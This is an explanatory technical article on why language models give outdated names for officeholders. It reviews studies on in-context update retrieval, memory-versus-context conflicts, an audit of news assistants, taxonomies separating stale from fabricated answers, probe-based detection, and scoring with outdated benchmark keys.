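A model doesn't need to recall the names if they are in the prompt. In *Diagnosing Retrieval Bias Under Multiple In-Context Knowledge Updates in Large Language Models*, Qiao, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of successive values for the same item and asked for the first and the last. One list contained 13 presidents of Italy, from Alcide De Gasperi to Sergio Mattarella. The records had no dates, but the prompt stated that their order showed which was latest.

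The first tests used lists of random English words, so that facts from training couldn't help or interfere. As the number of updates rose from 32 to 512, models still identified the first value well but got worse at identifying the last. This gap in accuracy grew fastest between 32 and 128 updates. In a sample of 100 lists with 32 updates, Llama 3.1 8B found the last value eight times and Qwen2.5-7B found it 36 times. Larger models generally did better, and the gap was much smaller for Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

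Real holder timelines are shorter. Qiao and colleagues adapted 164 lists from EvolveBench, with an average of about nine values each, and tried several ways of helping two of the models:

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B: last value correct | Qwen2.5-7B: last value correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 75.6% | 88.4% |
| List with two worked examples | 84.8% | 89.0% |
| Instruction to treat the list as a chain of updates | 84.8% | 89.0% |
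| Instruction to treat older values as obsolete | 76.8% | 87.8% |

With the plain list, the models found the first value 96.3% and 99.4% of the time. The gap between the first and last values also appeared when the researchers rewrote the lists as prose. Telling the models that older values were obsolete hardly helped, perhaps because they still had to work out which value was newest.

In a list like the Italian one, where each president appears once, these errors can't come from frequency bias within the prompt. For the random words, frequency in the training text can't explain them either, because that text doesn't show which word is the latest value. Models can therefore give an outdated answer just because they fail to follow a sequence. The errors also differed by model. In the random lists with 32 updates, Llama 3.1 8B tended to give values from earlier in the list, while Qwen2.5-7B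 gave values near the end or answers that weren't in the list.

A search engine would rarely return such a neat list, but it could return several pages from different years. The dates on those pages might make the task easier than in this experiment, but the pages might be out of order, and several could name the same former holder.

### Memory against a document

When a document contains only the new name, the model must still choose between that name and the one it learned in training. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, studied this choice in 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They put a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", before a question and checked whether the model answered with the false capital or the real one.

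Their results support a limited role for frequency. Of the 31 models, 17 gave the remembered capital more often for countries whose names are common in ordinary text. By analogy, a model might be more likely to keep to the chief executive it remembers when the company is famous. But the results are based on how common the country's name is, not how often text states its capital, and they don't show which of two remembered names a model would give.

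The effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on very large amounts of text may learn even rare facts well, or that the researchers' word counts may not match the models' real training data. A simpler explanation may be that these two models gave too few remembered answers for frequency to make much difference. With the standard wording, Qwen3-14B preferred the real capital in 0.0% of the sampled cases and Qwen3-32B in 2.1%.

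Wording had a much larger effect. When an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" replaced the question, Qwen3-14B preferred the remembered answer in 95.0% of cases. Fine-tuning had no consistent effect. Averaged over six kinds of fact, it reduced reliance on memory by 12.7 percentage points in the Qwen3 family but increased it by 20.9 points in the instruction-following versions of Ministral-3.

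Replacing the single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens helped more reliably. It made all 31 models more likely to use the supplied answer, with a median increase of 19 points. Repetition also helped, at least in the Pythia models, which chose the supplied answer 85% to 97% of the time when the false sentence appeared twice. But if a search returned three old pages naming A and one new page naming C, the latest holder, repetition might favor A, although the experiment did not include conflicting statements about the same country.

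For questions about a company's headquarters or founder, the models gave the remembered answer only 7% of the time on average. That is encouraging for updates about chief executives, but some of the smaller models had no remembered answer to give. The supplied statements were false, and a model may accept a new chief executive more readily than the claim that London is the capital of Poland. Fouilhé and colleagues say they did not study facts that change over time.

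### Former officeholders in deployed assistants

The best-documented cases from public assistants come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own sources where possible, and journalists then checked the answers and any sources cited.

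Of 2,709 answers to a shared set of questions, 20% had significant accuracy problems. This figure includes outdated information, invented details and other errors, so it doesn't measure how often the assistants named an earlier officeholder or gave an answer that was out of date because of their training cutoff. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes the broadcasters' additional questions.

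ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as pope after Leo XIV had replaced him, according to RTHK's *AI not a reliable source of news, study finds* (2025). DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that outdated answers the German broadcaster checked named Olaf Scholz as chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as NATO secretary general.

| Office | Name given | Successor took over | Was the change before the training cutoff? |
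|---|---|---|---|
| Pope | Francis | May 2025 | almost certainly not |
| German chancellor | Olaf Scholz | May 2025 | almost certainly not |
| NATO secretary general | Jens Stoltenberg | October 2024 | depends on the model |

The first two changes happened only weeks before the test. Developers usually take months to release a model after they finish collecting its training data, so the answers "Francis" and "Scholz" very probably came from data that predated the changes. The Scholz answer is also evidence against a simple preference for the most-mentioned name. Angela Merkel was chancellor for 16 years and Scholz for less than four, so a model with a strong frequency bias might well have named Merkel.

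Of the three answers, only Stoltenberg may be a case of an assistant naming an earlier officeholder despite having been trained on data that included the later one. His ten years leading NATO would fit frequency bias. But DW does not name the assistant, and some models available in mid-2025, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had training cutoffs before Mark Rutte took over. For such a model, Stoltenberg would be out of date because of the cutoff, like the other two answers.

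A current web page would have given the right name in all three cases, whatever the model's training cutoff. The assistant may not have searched, may have retrieved only old pages, or may have found a current page and still given the name it had learned in training. The published accounts don't show which of these happened. To find out, an audit would need to record whether each assistant searched and which pages it retrieved, along with the model's version and training cutoff.

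## How do researchers separate stale answers from fabricated ones?

Researchers can compare the name in an answer with a dated list of everyone who has held the office. If the name belongs to a former holder, the answer is stale, and if it isn't on the list, the answer is fabricated. Many studies don't make this comparison. The broadcasters' audit of AI assistants counted outdated names and invented details together as accuracy problems. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that most papers on hallucination (false or unsupported statements by language models) also measure a single error rate.

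In one study, researchers asked six models who held an office on a given date and checked the names against a timeline of officeholders. When the office had changed hands after a model's training cutoff, about seven in ten of the wrong answers did not name anyone on the timeline.

### Two meanings of "fabricated"

Surveys disagree about whether an outdated answer is a hallucination. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models*, treat hallucination and outdated information as separate topics within a wider problem of factuality. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists outdated and unverifiable statements as different types of hallucination. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) likewise lists outdated references and fabricated sources as different types of hallucination.

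Other schemes have no separate class for outdated facts and classify statements by whether evidence can refute them. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) divides factual errors into contradictions, such as naming Thomas Edison as the inventor of the telephone, and fabrications, which nobody can verify. *HAD* (2025) makes a similar division and reserves "fabricated entity" for things with no basis in the real world. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) instructs a model that marks answers not to count a wrong identity as a fabrication if it merely contradicts an established fact.

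Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, draw the line elsewhere. They use "confabulation" for any name that does not appear on the holder timeline, even if it belongs to a real person. The difference matters for someone like E in the four-holder example, a finance director who never ran the company:

| Scheme | Answer names A, a former chief executive | Answer names E, the finance director | Answer names a person who does not exist |
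|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | outdated information | hallucination or lack of domain knowledge | hallucination |
| *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* | contradiction | contradiction | fabrication |
| *HAD* | contradiction | contradiction | fabrication |
| Elbadry and colleagues | stale recall | confabulation | confabulation |

The last row corresponds to a fabricated answer, meaning one that names someone who never held the office. Elbadry and colleagues object that existing taxonomies group stale and confabulated answers together as "factual fabrication", and they cite *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*. The survey would indeed put A and E in the same class, but by its definitions that class is contradiction rather than fabrication.

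Some researchers classify errors by cause instead. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) treats outdated knowledge as one cause of hallucination and has a separate set of test questions for it. *HACK* (2025) focuses on answers that conflict with what the model knows, which would include A only if the model had learned about C. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* notes that "confabulation" originally meant an error caused by missing or inaccessible knowledge, which could also describe A. A holder timeline can't show the cause of an error because it records who held the office, not what the model learned.

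### Matching each answer to a timeline

Elbadry and colleagues wrote 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts for *The Geometry of Forgetting*, the first version (May 2026) of a paper that also circulates as *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*. The questions cover heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners, and each names a year between 2010 and 2026, as in "Who coaches PSG in 2026?" The timelines for these facts come from a Wikidata snapshot of 27 April 2026.

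The researchers put the questions to six open, instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models' training cutoffs run from September 2022 for Llama 2 to June 2024 for Qwen-2.5 and two sizes of Gemma 2. Each model answered under greedy decoding in at most 25 tokens, and software then checked whether the answer matched a name on the timeline.

An appendix describes how the software classified each answer. It first checked whether the correct holder for the year in the question had taken over after the model's cutoff, and then when the person the model named had left the post.

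| Class | Correct holder took over after the cutoff? | Person named by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | no | the correct holder |
| Anachronism | no | another holder, who left before the cutoff |
| Stale recall | yes | a holder who left before the cutoff |
| Obsolete-current | yes | the holder at cutoff |
| Confabulation | yes | nobody on the timeline |

The paper calls the cutoff "effective" but defines it as the latest date in the training data and uses one date per model. This does not account for sources on which a model's knowledge ends earlier. Some answers classed as stale recall could therefore come from a model whose training text about the office in question stopped a year or two before the cutoff.

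### Tuchel and Wolf

The main text and the appendix describe stale recall differently. According to the main text, a stale recall "retrieves a holder that was correct during training", which sounds like the holder at cutoff. The appendix assigns that person to the obsolete-current class and keeps stale recall for people who had already gone. The paper's own examples, both answers from Llama 2, follow the appendix:

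| Question | Name given | Time in post | Holder in September 2022 | Class in the paper | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026 | Thomas Tuchel | July 2018 to December 2020 | Christophe Galtier | stale recall | earlier-holder |
| Governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 | Tom Wolf | January 2015 to January 2023 | Tom Wolf | obsolete-current | cutoff-stale |

Tuchel was the correct answer for some of the years that Llama 2's training text covers, so the main text's wording is defensible if "during training" means at any time covered by the data. But a reader who takes it to mean the cutoff date would think the paper's stale recall figures count answers like Wolf, when they count answers like Tuchel.

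Tuchel had been gone for 21 months by the cutoff. Mauricio Pochettino replaced him and stayed until July 2022, when Galtier took over. A one-year lag in Llama 2's knowledge would have produced Pochettino's name, so if a lag caused the error, the model's text about the club must have ended before his appointment in January 2021.

Tuchel was not the longest-serving recent coach either, since Laurent Blanc held the post longer, from 2013 to 2016. Tuchel may have been the most mentioned, as he led the club to its first Champions League final and then stayed in the news by winning the competition with Chelsea. The paper has no mention counts, so frequency bias remains a guess.

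Wolf is a simpler case, although the question complicates it by asking about 2024. He was governor at the cutoff in September 2022, and Josh Shapiro won the election to succeed him two months later. A model with perfect knowledge of its training text would have named Wolf if the question had given no date. But Pennsylvania doesn't allow a governor a third consecutive term, so text from before the cutoff could have shown that Wolf would leave in January 2023 and that Shapiro was one of the candidates to replace him.

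### Whom did the wrong answers name?

Elbadry and colleagues give the number of answers in each class for each model. The table shows the three classes of wrong answer for questions whose correct holder took over after the cutoff, with shares calculated from those counts:

| Model | Left before the cutoff | Holder at cutoff | Not on the timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 190 (16%) | 165 (14%) | 864 (71%) |
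| Mistral-7B | 58 (12%) | 46 (9%) | 395 (79%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76 (16%) | 81 (17%) | 332 (68%) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 18 (7%) | 19 (7%) | 226 (86%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71 (27%) | 56 (21%) | 135 (52%) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41 (16%) | 29 (11%) | 187 (73%) |
| Total | 454 (15%) | 396 (13%) | 2,139 (72%) |

Llama 2 accounts for 41% of the stale answers because it has the earliest cutoff, and more facts had changed since then. But names from outside the timeline are the largest group for every model.

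Of the 850 answers that named a real former holder, 53% named someone who had left before the cutoff, with little variation between models (48% to 59%). Answers naming the holder at the cutoff were about as common. This near-even split doesn't show that the models preferred earlier holders, because an office has only one holder at the cutoff but may have had several before. A model picking at random from three earlier holders and the holder at the cutoff would name an earlier one 75% of the time. Unless the timelines were very short, these models named the holder at the cutoff more often than random picking would.

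The anachronism class is much larger, with 1,903 answers. In each, the correct holder had taken over by the cutoff, so the model could have learned the name, but it named someone else who had left before the cutoff. Many of the questions were about past years, however. If a model answers a question about 2014 with someone who took over in 2018, the name is too recent, but the answer still counts as an anachronism. The published counts don't separate such answers from those that name an earlier holder.

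The paper's example of an anachronism is an outdated answer. Asked who owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, Llama 2 named Toshiba instead of Sharp. Sharp had bought about 80% of the business in 2018, but Toshiba kept the rest until mid-2020. Because ownership can be shared, these questions are weaker evidence about officeholders than the others, but the paper's counts combine all four kinds of fact.

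### How many of the unlisted names were invented?

An unlisted name may still belong to a real person. In the paper's example, Llama 2 named Slaven Bilić as the coach of NK Lokomotiva, a club in Zagreb. Bilić is a well-known Croatian coach who managed Lokomotiv Moscow in 2012 and 2013, so the model may have confused the two clubs. Naming a caretaker coach who is missing from Wikidata would also count as a confabulation.

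The matching software can make errors in both directions. It tries an exact match first, then looser ones, such as the last name alone or part of a name, so a reply naming an invented "John Wolf" as governor of Pennsylvania could count as Tom Wolf. If a reply fits more than one holder, the software treats it as matching none, which moves some real former holders into the confabulation class. Replies cut off at the 25-token limit before giving a name could also be classed as confabulations, unless the software recognised them as refusals. Elbadry and colleagues ran 73 regression tests on the procedure, but such tests check that the code follows its rules, which can themselves mislabel a reply.

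The year in the question probably affected the answers too. Llama 2's training data had no text about who would coach a club in 2026, almost four years after its cutoff. Football coaches rarely last that long, so a new name wasn't necessarily a worse guess than the coach named in that data. The model might name former holders more often if the question had no date, so the study doesn't show how many answers to an undated question are stale and how many are fabricated.

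Many of the unlisted names may be answers about offices whose holders the models could rarely name. When the correct holder was already in office by the cutoff, the six models gave 2,615 correct answers. Another 12,473 answers fell into a group that the paper labels "stable-confab" and uses only to train its classifiers. The appendix defines this group as answers naming someone who held the office at the cutoff and has since left, but its name and size suggest that it consists mostly of unlisted names. If so, the models usually failed to name any holder even when their training data could have contained the right one, and a model that gives an unlisted name after a handover may not have been able to name the previous holder either.

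### Does low confidence reveal a stale answer?

A common way to look for unreliable answers is to measure how widely a model spreads its probabilities. For a single token, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v P(v)\log P(v)$$

where the sum runs over every token the model could choose. It is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the choice becomes more even. Elbadry and colleagues report mean entropies of 1.12 for stable-correct answers, 1.99 for stale recalls and 2.93 for confabulations. If they used natural logarithms, these values match even choices among about three, seven and nineteen tokens.

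The classes' average entropies fall in a useful order, but the classes overlap a great deal. When Elbadry and colleagues flagged answers above the 80th percentile of entropy, 55% of stale recalls went unflagged on average, ranging from 37% for Llama 3.1 to 72% for Qwen-2.5. About 31% of stale recalls had lower entropy than the median correct answer. Lowering the threshold would catch more stale recalls but would also flag more correct answers.

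Asking the same question several times doesn't reliably separate stale answers from fabricated ones. If a model names the same former coach every time, the semantic entropy of its answers is low. A fabricated name is more likely to change between attempts, but a model can also repeat a fabricated name.

The paper also reports that token entropy is barely better than guessing at detecting "drift", its term for a change in the correct answer since the cutoff, with an AUROC of 0.53. This is compatible with the difference in mean entropy between correct and stale answers, because drift is a property of the fact, and a model can be right or wrong about a fact that hasn't changed. The unchanged facts in this test probably included many that the models didn't know, and uncertainty about those would hide the difference between a confident correct answer and a less confident stale one. The comparison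 between correct and stale answers is more relevant to a user with a single answer, but the paper gives no AUROC for it.

### Reading the model's internal state

Elbadry and colleagues got much better results from *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. A probe takes the numbers that make up the state at one layer, *h*, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds the results to a constant and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

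$$\text{score} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The researchers trained a probe for each model to tell stale recalls from confabulations and tested it on facts left out of its training data. The AUROC ranged from 0.89 for Qwen-2.5 to 0.99 for Mistral and the smaller Gemma, with a mean of 0.96.

Some of these results rest on very few answers. Qwen-2.5 produced only 18 stale recalls in the study, and the researchers kept a fifth of the facts for testing, which would leave about four of those recalls in the test set. The 95% confidence interval for Qwen-2.5 runs from 0.76 to 0.98. The estimates for Llama 2, which had 190 stale recalls, are more reliable.

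It is also unclear what the probes detect. They read the model's state at the first meaningful token of the answer, when the model has already begun to produce a name. A probe could separate the classes by detecting names that the model links strongly to an organisation, or by distinguishing famous offices from obscure ones. Either method would help to catch fabricated answers, but would not show that the model contains any sign that a name is out of date.

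Elbadry and colleagues used a separate set of probes to detect drift itself. The probes first scored at least 0.94, partly because the year in a question could rule out drift, which is only possible after the model's cutoff. When the researchers restricted the test to years after the cutoff, the scores fell to between 0.83 and 0.95. This restriction removes most of the shortcut but perhaps not all of it, because an office is still more likely to have changed hands by 2026 than by 2024. The scores were also highest for the three models with the earliest cutoffs, whose questions covered the most years.

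A stronger test gave two models with different cutoffs the same questions, about facts that had changed between those cutoffs. For the 618 questions used with Llama 2 and Mistral, a score from Llama 2's drift probe was higher than one from Mistral's in 99.8% of comparisons, and the other model pairs gave similar results. Because both models got the same questions, wording alone can't explain the difference. But each model had its own probe, which could have learned that 2024 is a late year for Llama 2 and an early one for Mistral, so the test doesn't fully rule out that the probes used the year as a shortcut.

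No model can know about a handover after its training data ended. If the probes detect more than the year, they must rely on something the model learned beforehand, such as how long someone had already served or how strongly several names compete. Elbadry and colleagues favour competition between names as the explanation. They calculated the average difference in state between stale and correct answers about heads of government, and added a large multiple of it to the models' states. This lowered the score of the outdated name in all five models tested. It also weakened many correct and fabricated answers, so the researchers don't interpret the difference as a signal of staleness alone.

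Removing the same component changed none of 300 answers from Llama 2 and about 9% of those from Mistral. The state may therefore contain information that separates kinds of answer but has little influence on the name the model gives.

Elbadry and colleagues measured how much each layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, contributed to the score of the name the model chose. The pattern across layers was similar for stale recalls and confabulations, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.997 depending on the model. This helps explain why a model can give a fabricated name with as much confidence as a former holder's.

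### Why did another detector fail?

Hossain and colleagues' classifiers for finding conflicts were also linear, but they did little better than guessing. Both results can be right because the classifiers were trained to detect different things.

Suppose a model with the end-of-2023 cutoff names A when asked who runs the company in 2026. Elbadry and colleagues would call this a stale recall, because A left before the cutoff and D took over after it. Their probe only has to distinguish A from an unlisted name such as E. The classifier built by Hossain and colleagues has to detect a parametric temporal conflict, for instance between B and C, which can exist only if the model has learned something about both. A model can name A whether or not it has learned about C, so recognising a former holder's name doesn't show whether the model has learned a newer one.

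The conflict classifier also had less information, because it used the model's state for the question alone, before the model began to answer, and the question had no date. Conflicts made up only 2% to 7% of the test pairs. Rarity doesn't lower an AUROC by itself, but it left just 123 examples of conflict for training the classifier for the smallest Qwen model. Another difference is that Hossain and colleagues used base models, while Elbadry and colleagues used models trained to follow instructions.

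Overlap between training and test questions probably doesn't explain the gap. Hossain and colleagues obtained AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.69 when the same organisation could appear in both sets, and the scores fell by 0.03 to 0.13 when each organisation was limited to one set. Elbadry and colleagues split their data by fact rather than by organisation, but their 1,342 facts cover 1,334 entities, so few entities could have appeared in both sets.

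A more plausible shortcut is the kind of office. In the test by Hossain and colleagues, the classifier for Mistral wrongly flagged a conflict in 29% of the head-of-state pairs that had none and 26% of such chief executive pairs, compared with 6% to 13% for the other offices. Conflicts were more common for heads of state and chief executives, so the classifier had apparently learned to recognise the office more than the conflict. The probes for stale recall could have used the same shortcut if most stale answers concerned governments and most unlisted names concerned football clubs. Testing them on heads of government alone would show how much of the AUROC remains without that shortcut.

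Neither detector separates answers like Tuchel from answers like Wolf. That distinction is closer to the question of frequency against recency, because the training data could have included a later holder of the post only in Tuchel's case. Llama 2 gave 190 answers like Tuchel and 165 like Wolf, enough to train and test a probe for the difference.

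## What does a former holder's name prove, and how should it be scored?

When a model names a former holder, the answer is out of date, but the name alone doesn't show why. The office may have changed hands after the training cutoff. The model's knowledge of the office may end before the cutoff, or the model may have learned the newer name but ranked the older one higher. It may also have guessed a prominent person connected with the organisation who happened to be a former holder.

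Meem, Rashid and colleagues (2024) give an example in *PAT-Questions* that fits all four causes. When they asked who coached the team that Cristiano Ronaldo was playing for, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 named Ole Gunnar Solskjær, who left Manchester United in November 2021. They list the model's cutoff as January 2022, which would make Solskjær a former holder. But Zhao and colleagues list September 2021 for the version of ChatGPT they tested, and Solskjær was still in charge then. Even if the later date is right, the model may have had little text from the last two months, or far more text about Solskjær than about his successor, Ralf Rangnick. Solskjær also scored the goal that won United the 1999 Champions League, so the model could have named him by guessing a famous person linked to the club.

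Another model, Falcon-7B, named Zlatan Ibrahimović, who had played for United but never coached it. If he had once coached the club, the same guess would have looked like an outdated answer.

### How much does the name prove?

Unless it is guessing, a model that names a former holder has learned that the person held the office. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the probability that the name came from such a memory:

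$$P(\text{memory} \mid \text{former holder}) = \frac{P(\text{former holder} \mid \text{memory})\,P(\text{memory})}{P(\text{former holder} \mid \text{memory})\,P(\text{memory}) + P(\text{former holder} \mid \text{guess})\,P(\text{guess})}$$

Suppose that faulty memory and guessing are equally likely explanations for an answer before anyone sees it. If faulty memory produces a former holder's name 90% of the time and guessing does so 10% of the time, seeing such a name raises the probability of faulty memory from 50% to 90%. If half of guesses name former holders, the probability rises only to 64%. These numbers are illustrative, but the result depends heavily on how often a guess would name a former holder.

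How often a guess happens to name a former holder varies by office. If a founder ran a company for decades before stepping down, that former chief executive may well be the most famous person connected with it, and many guesses will name them. For the mayor of a small town, a guess could be almost any name in the local language. If only one guess in a thousand matches a former mayor, a match is strong evidence of memory and would raise its probability from 10% to 99%. This assumes that the full name matches. Software that accepts a surname alone would count many more lucky guesses as matches.

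The choice between former holders can also help to identify the cause. In the four-holder example, A and B both left before the cutoff, so a change after the cutoff can't explain why the model didn't name C. Suppose the other three causes would lead to A or B with these probabilities:

| Cause | Names A | Names B |
|---|---|---|
| Early effective cutoff | 20% | 70% |
| Newer name outweighed | 72% | 18% |
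| Guess | 8% | 2% |

If the causes were equally likely beforehand, an answer of A would imply a 72% probability that the newer name was outweighed, 20% that the effective cutoff was early, and 8% that the model guessed. An answer of B would make an early effective cutoff the most likely cause, at 78%.

The table assumes that A has the most mentions. In the version where B had a scandal, frequency bias and an early effective cutoff would both favour B, so B's name would not help to tell them apart. Mention counts don't rule out guessing either, because text that makes A famous also makes A a more likely guess.

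### Checks that separate the causes

Further tests can narrow down the cause. These are the results that each cause would usually produce:

| Check | Changed after cutoff | Early effective cutoff | Newer name outweighed | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did the person leave? | after the cutoff | before the cutoff | before the cutoff | either |
| Add a date cue | same name | same name | newer name | unpredictable |
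| Ask when the person left and who came next | no reliable answer | no reliable answer | correct answer | no reliable answer |
| Ask ten times | mostly one name | mostly one name | older and newer names | often several names |
| Test offices whose latest holder is also the longest-serving | holder at cutoff | earlier holder if the change was recent | latest holder | unpredictable |

The simplest check is to compare the date an office changed hands with the model's cutoff. *Look It Up* (2025), a study of models' built-in web search, used this check to choose questions about roles and offices. The researchers consulted Wikipedia revision histories and news reports by hand and kept only questions whose answers they could show had changed after the cutoff. A model can give the current answer to these questions only by searching or guessing, so they suit a test of search. A study of answers that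 name a former holder needs offices that changed hands before the cutoff, preferably by several years, so that a short lag in the model's knowledge can't explain the error.

People who return to an office complicate the comparison. A model whose training data ended in 2020 would probably name Donald Trump as the US president in 2026, and it would be right even though its information was six years old. When someone has served more than once, Elbadry and colleagues use the most recently ended term that began by the cutoff.

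If a model gives the newer name when the prompt includes a date, this suggests that it had learned the name. But the average effect of adding a date is small. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, a date raised the newer name's probability by about 9% to 20% per token, averaged over all the pairs. Meem and colleagues put "Assume it is now December 2021" before their questions and compared the answers with what was true that month. On simple questions, the added sentence raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 8.6% to 10.5% and Llama-2-7B's from 9.8% to 10.0%. About half of those questions asked for the team, employer or officeholder before the current one, so the model had to know the order as well as the names. If a model does not give the newer name even with a date, it may not have learned the name, or the date may not be enough to retrieve it.

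Hossain and colleagues point out that search, editing a model's weights and further training are all based on the assumption that an outdated answer is a sign of missing information. If the model already has the newer name, adding a date to the prompt may be enough.

Follow-up questions test whether the model has learned about the handover. If it names A but states that A left at the start of 2020 and that C now runs the company, it has the newer information. The researcher should ask them in a new conversation so that the first answer doesn't influence the second. "Who succeeded A?" also implies that A has left, which could prompt the model to invent a successor. Asking the same question about people who were still in office at the cutoff would show how often the model does this.

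Asking when the person's term began can help detect guesses. Suppose a model that remembers A's appointment gives the right year 60% of the time, and one that is guessing gives it 5% of the time. A correct year would then raise the probability that the model remembers the appointment from 64% to 96%. In *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering*, asking for the start date also raised agreement between the automatic "incorrect" label and human judgement from 0.39 to 0.64. That label covers fabricated names, and even at 0.64 many answers are misclassified.

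Drawing several answers at random can reveal a newer name that greedy decoding misses. If C has a probability of 35%, the chance that it never appears in ten answers is about 1%. If C's probability is 5%, that chance is 60%, so ten answers aren't enough to conclude that the name is missing.

Elbadry and colleagues describe stale answers as "perfectly self-consistent" across samples. This is hard to reconcile with the average token entropy they report for those answers, which matches an even choice among about seven tokens. Some of the variation may come from different ways of writing the same name. They also sampled only from the most likely tokens, which together made up 95% of the probability, and this can exclude a rare newer name from the samples.

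Offices whose latest holder has also served the longest can serve as a control. Frequency bias would usually favor the right name there, so many errors would suggest missing knowledge or guessing. Researchers should still check mention counts, since a predecessor who served briefly may have made more news. *ViAdminShift* uses a related control by including places that Vietnam's 2025 reform left unchanged. If a model also does badly on those, its errors on the changed places are weaker evidence that old answers are interfering with its recall of the new ones.

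### Partial credit for older answers

Researchers also have to decide how many marks an outdated answer should get. Zhao and colleagues tried a *decayed score*, which gives less credit the longer an answer has been out of date. For a target year *j*, they compared the answer with the correct one for every year *i* from 2000 to 2023 and reduced the F1 score by a factor of 0.8 for each year between the two:

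$$F_{\text{decay}}^{\,j} = \max_i \left(F^{\,i} \times 0.8^{|i-j|}\right)$$

A decayed score gives an answer 80% credit if it was last right one year before the target year, 51% if three years before, and 11% if ten years before. The largest version of Llama 2 had a decayed score of 34.1 for 2022, about twice its strict score, which counts only the 2022 answers. Fine-tuning on 2022 answers raised the decayed score by only 19%, much less than it raised the strict score, because the original model was already getting credit for its older answers.

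This credit reflects what Zhao and colleagues call "graceful degradation", the idea that a model that doesn't know the latest answer should give the most recent one it does know. They also trained a version of Llama 2 to do this. For each training question, they found the latest year for which the model could produce the right answer, and taught it to state that year before answering. This version scored 25.7 on the 2022 answers, slightly below the 27.9 of the model trained only on 2022, but it had a higher best-match score (57.9 compared with 55.4). Stating the year also lets the reader see that the answer may be old.

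The decayed score works fairly well for errors caused by an early effective cutoff, because the number of years since the named person left roughly measures how far the model's knowledge lags, but it works badly for frequency bias. Suppose a model always names a company's most-mentioned holder. It gets 80% of the marks if that person left a year ago and 11% if they left ten years ago, although it made the same mistake in both cases.

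Counting years also leaves out how many people have held the office since. In three years, a football club may have had four coaches while a central bank changed governor once. Naming the person who left three years ago scores 51% in both cases. Researchers would measure frequency bias better by reporting how often the model names the most-mentioned holder when someone else is the latest.

### When the answer key is out of date

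Even strict scoring gives wrong results if the answer key is out of date. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, examined time-sensitive questions in five widely used benchmarks. They compared the official answers with current ones that software had found on the web, and tested eight models released in 2023 and 2024. The last column shows how often a model gave the current answer but was marked wrong because the key had a different one.

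| Benchmark | Official answer outdated by 19 July 2025 | Current answer marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 37% | 9–20% |
| BoolQ | 64% | 8–17% |
| Natural Questions | 24% | 10–24% |
| TruthfulQA | 37% | 8–23% |
| SelfAware | 28% | 11–22% |

All the percentages are shares of the time-sensitive questions, not of the whole benchmarks. These questions cover much more than officeholders. One question is which country has the most people. SelfAware's answer key lists China, so a model that correctly answers India gets no credit.

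The figures are approximate. When annotators reviewed 105 of the web answers, about 90% matched the evidence the software had found, so retrieval errors could explain much of the lowest figure. The results for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions also look too high. It was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 24.06% of the questions, but only 24.19% had an outdated key, so a model released a year earlier would have given the current answer to almost every question whose answer had changed. GPT-4o-mini had also extracted answers from the search results, so its own errors may have made the two sets of answers agree.

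BoolQ questions require a yes or no, so a model that guessed should match the current answer about half the time. The eight models did so on only 12% to 27% of the questions with an outdated answer key. Either they mostly gave the old answers, or errors in the web answers inflated the 64%.

An old answer key can also reward the error that researchers are trying to measure. In the four-holder example, a benchmark written in 2019 would give full marks for A and none for D. Some benchmarks also supply outdated text. Without the passages that come with BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B's answers agreed slightly more with the current facts than with the old key. When Jiang and colleagues gave it the passages, its answers agreed more with the old key.

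Meem and colleagues addressed this by storing a Wikidata query with each of their 6,172 questions, so that software can fetch the current answer. They promised quarterly updates but warned that Wikidata can be out of date. A study of former holders also needs to keep the old answers and their dates. If an update replaces A with D, a scorer using the new key can't tell a former holder from someone who never held the office.

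### Should an outdated name count as a lesser error?

The case for leniency is strongest when the office changed hands after the model's training cutoff. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for hallucination, argues that errors caused by outdated knowledge "should not be considered hallucinations", because a model can't have learned what happened after its training data ended. It therefore excludes tests that require newer knowledge.

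A former holder's name is also easier to correct than an invented one, which gives the reader nothing to follow. The former holder's Wikipedia page will often name the next holder, and the reader can reach the current one in a few more steps. Elbadry and colleagues similarly distinguish between a "recoverable" fact from training and a hallucination.

But a former holder's real connection to the office can also make the error harder to notice. Someone who searches for A and the company's name will find twelve years of articles that name A as its head. A search for an invented name would probably return nothing, which is a clearer warning. The outdated answer is also wrong about two real people: A, who no longer holds the post, and D, who does.

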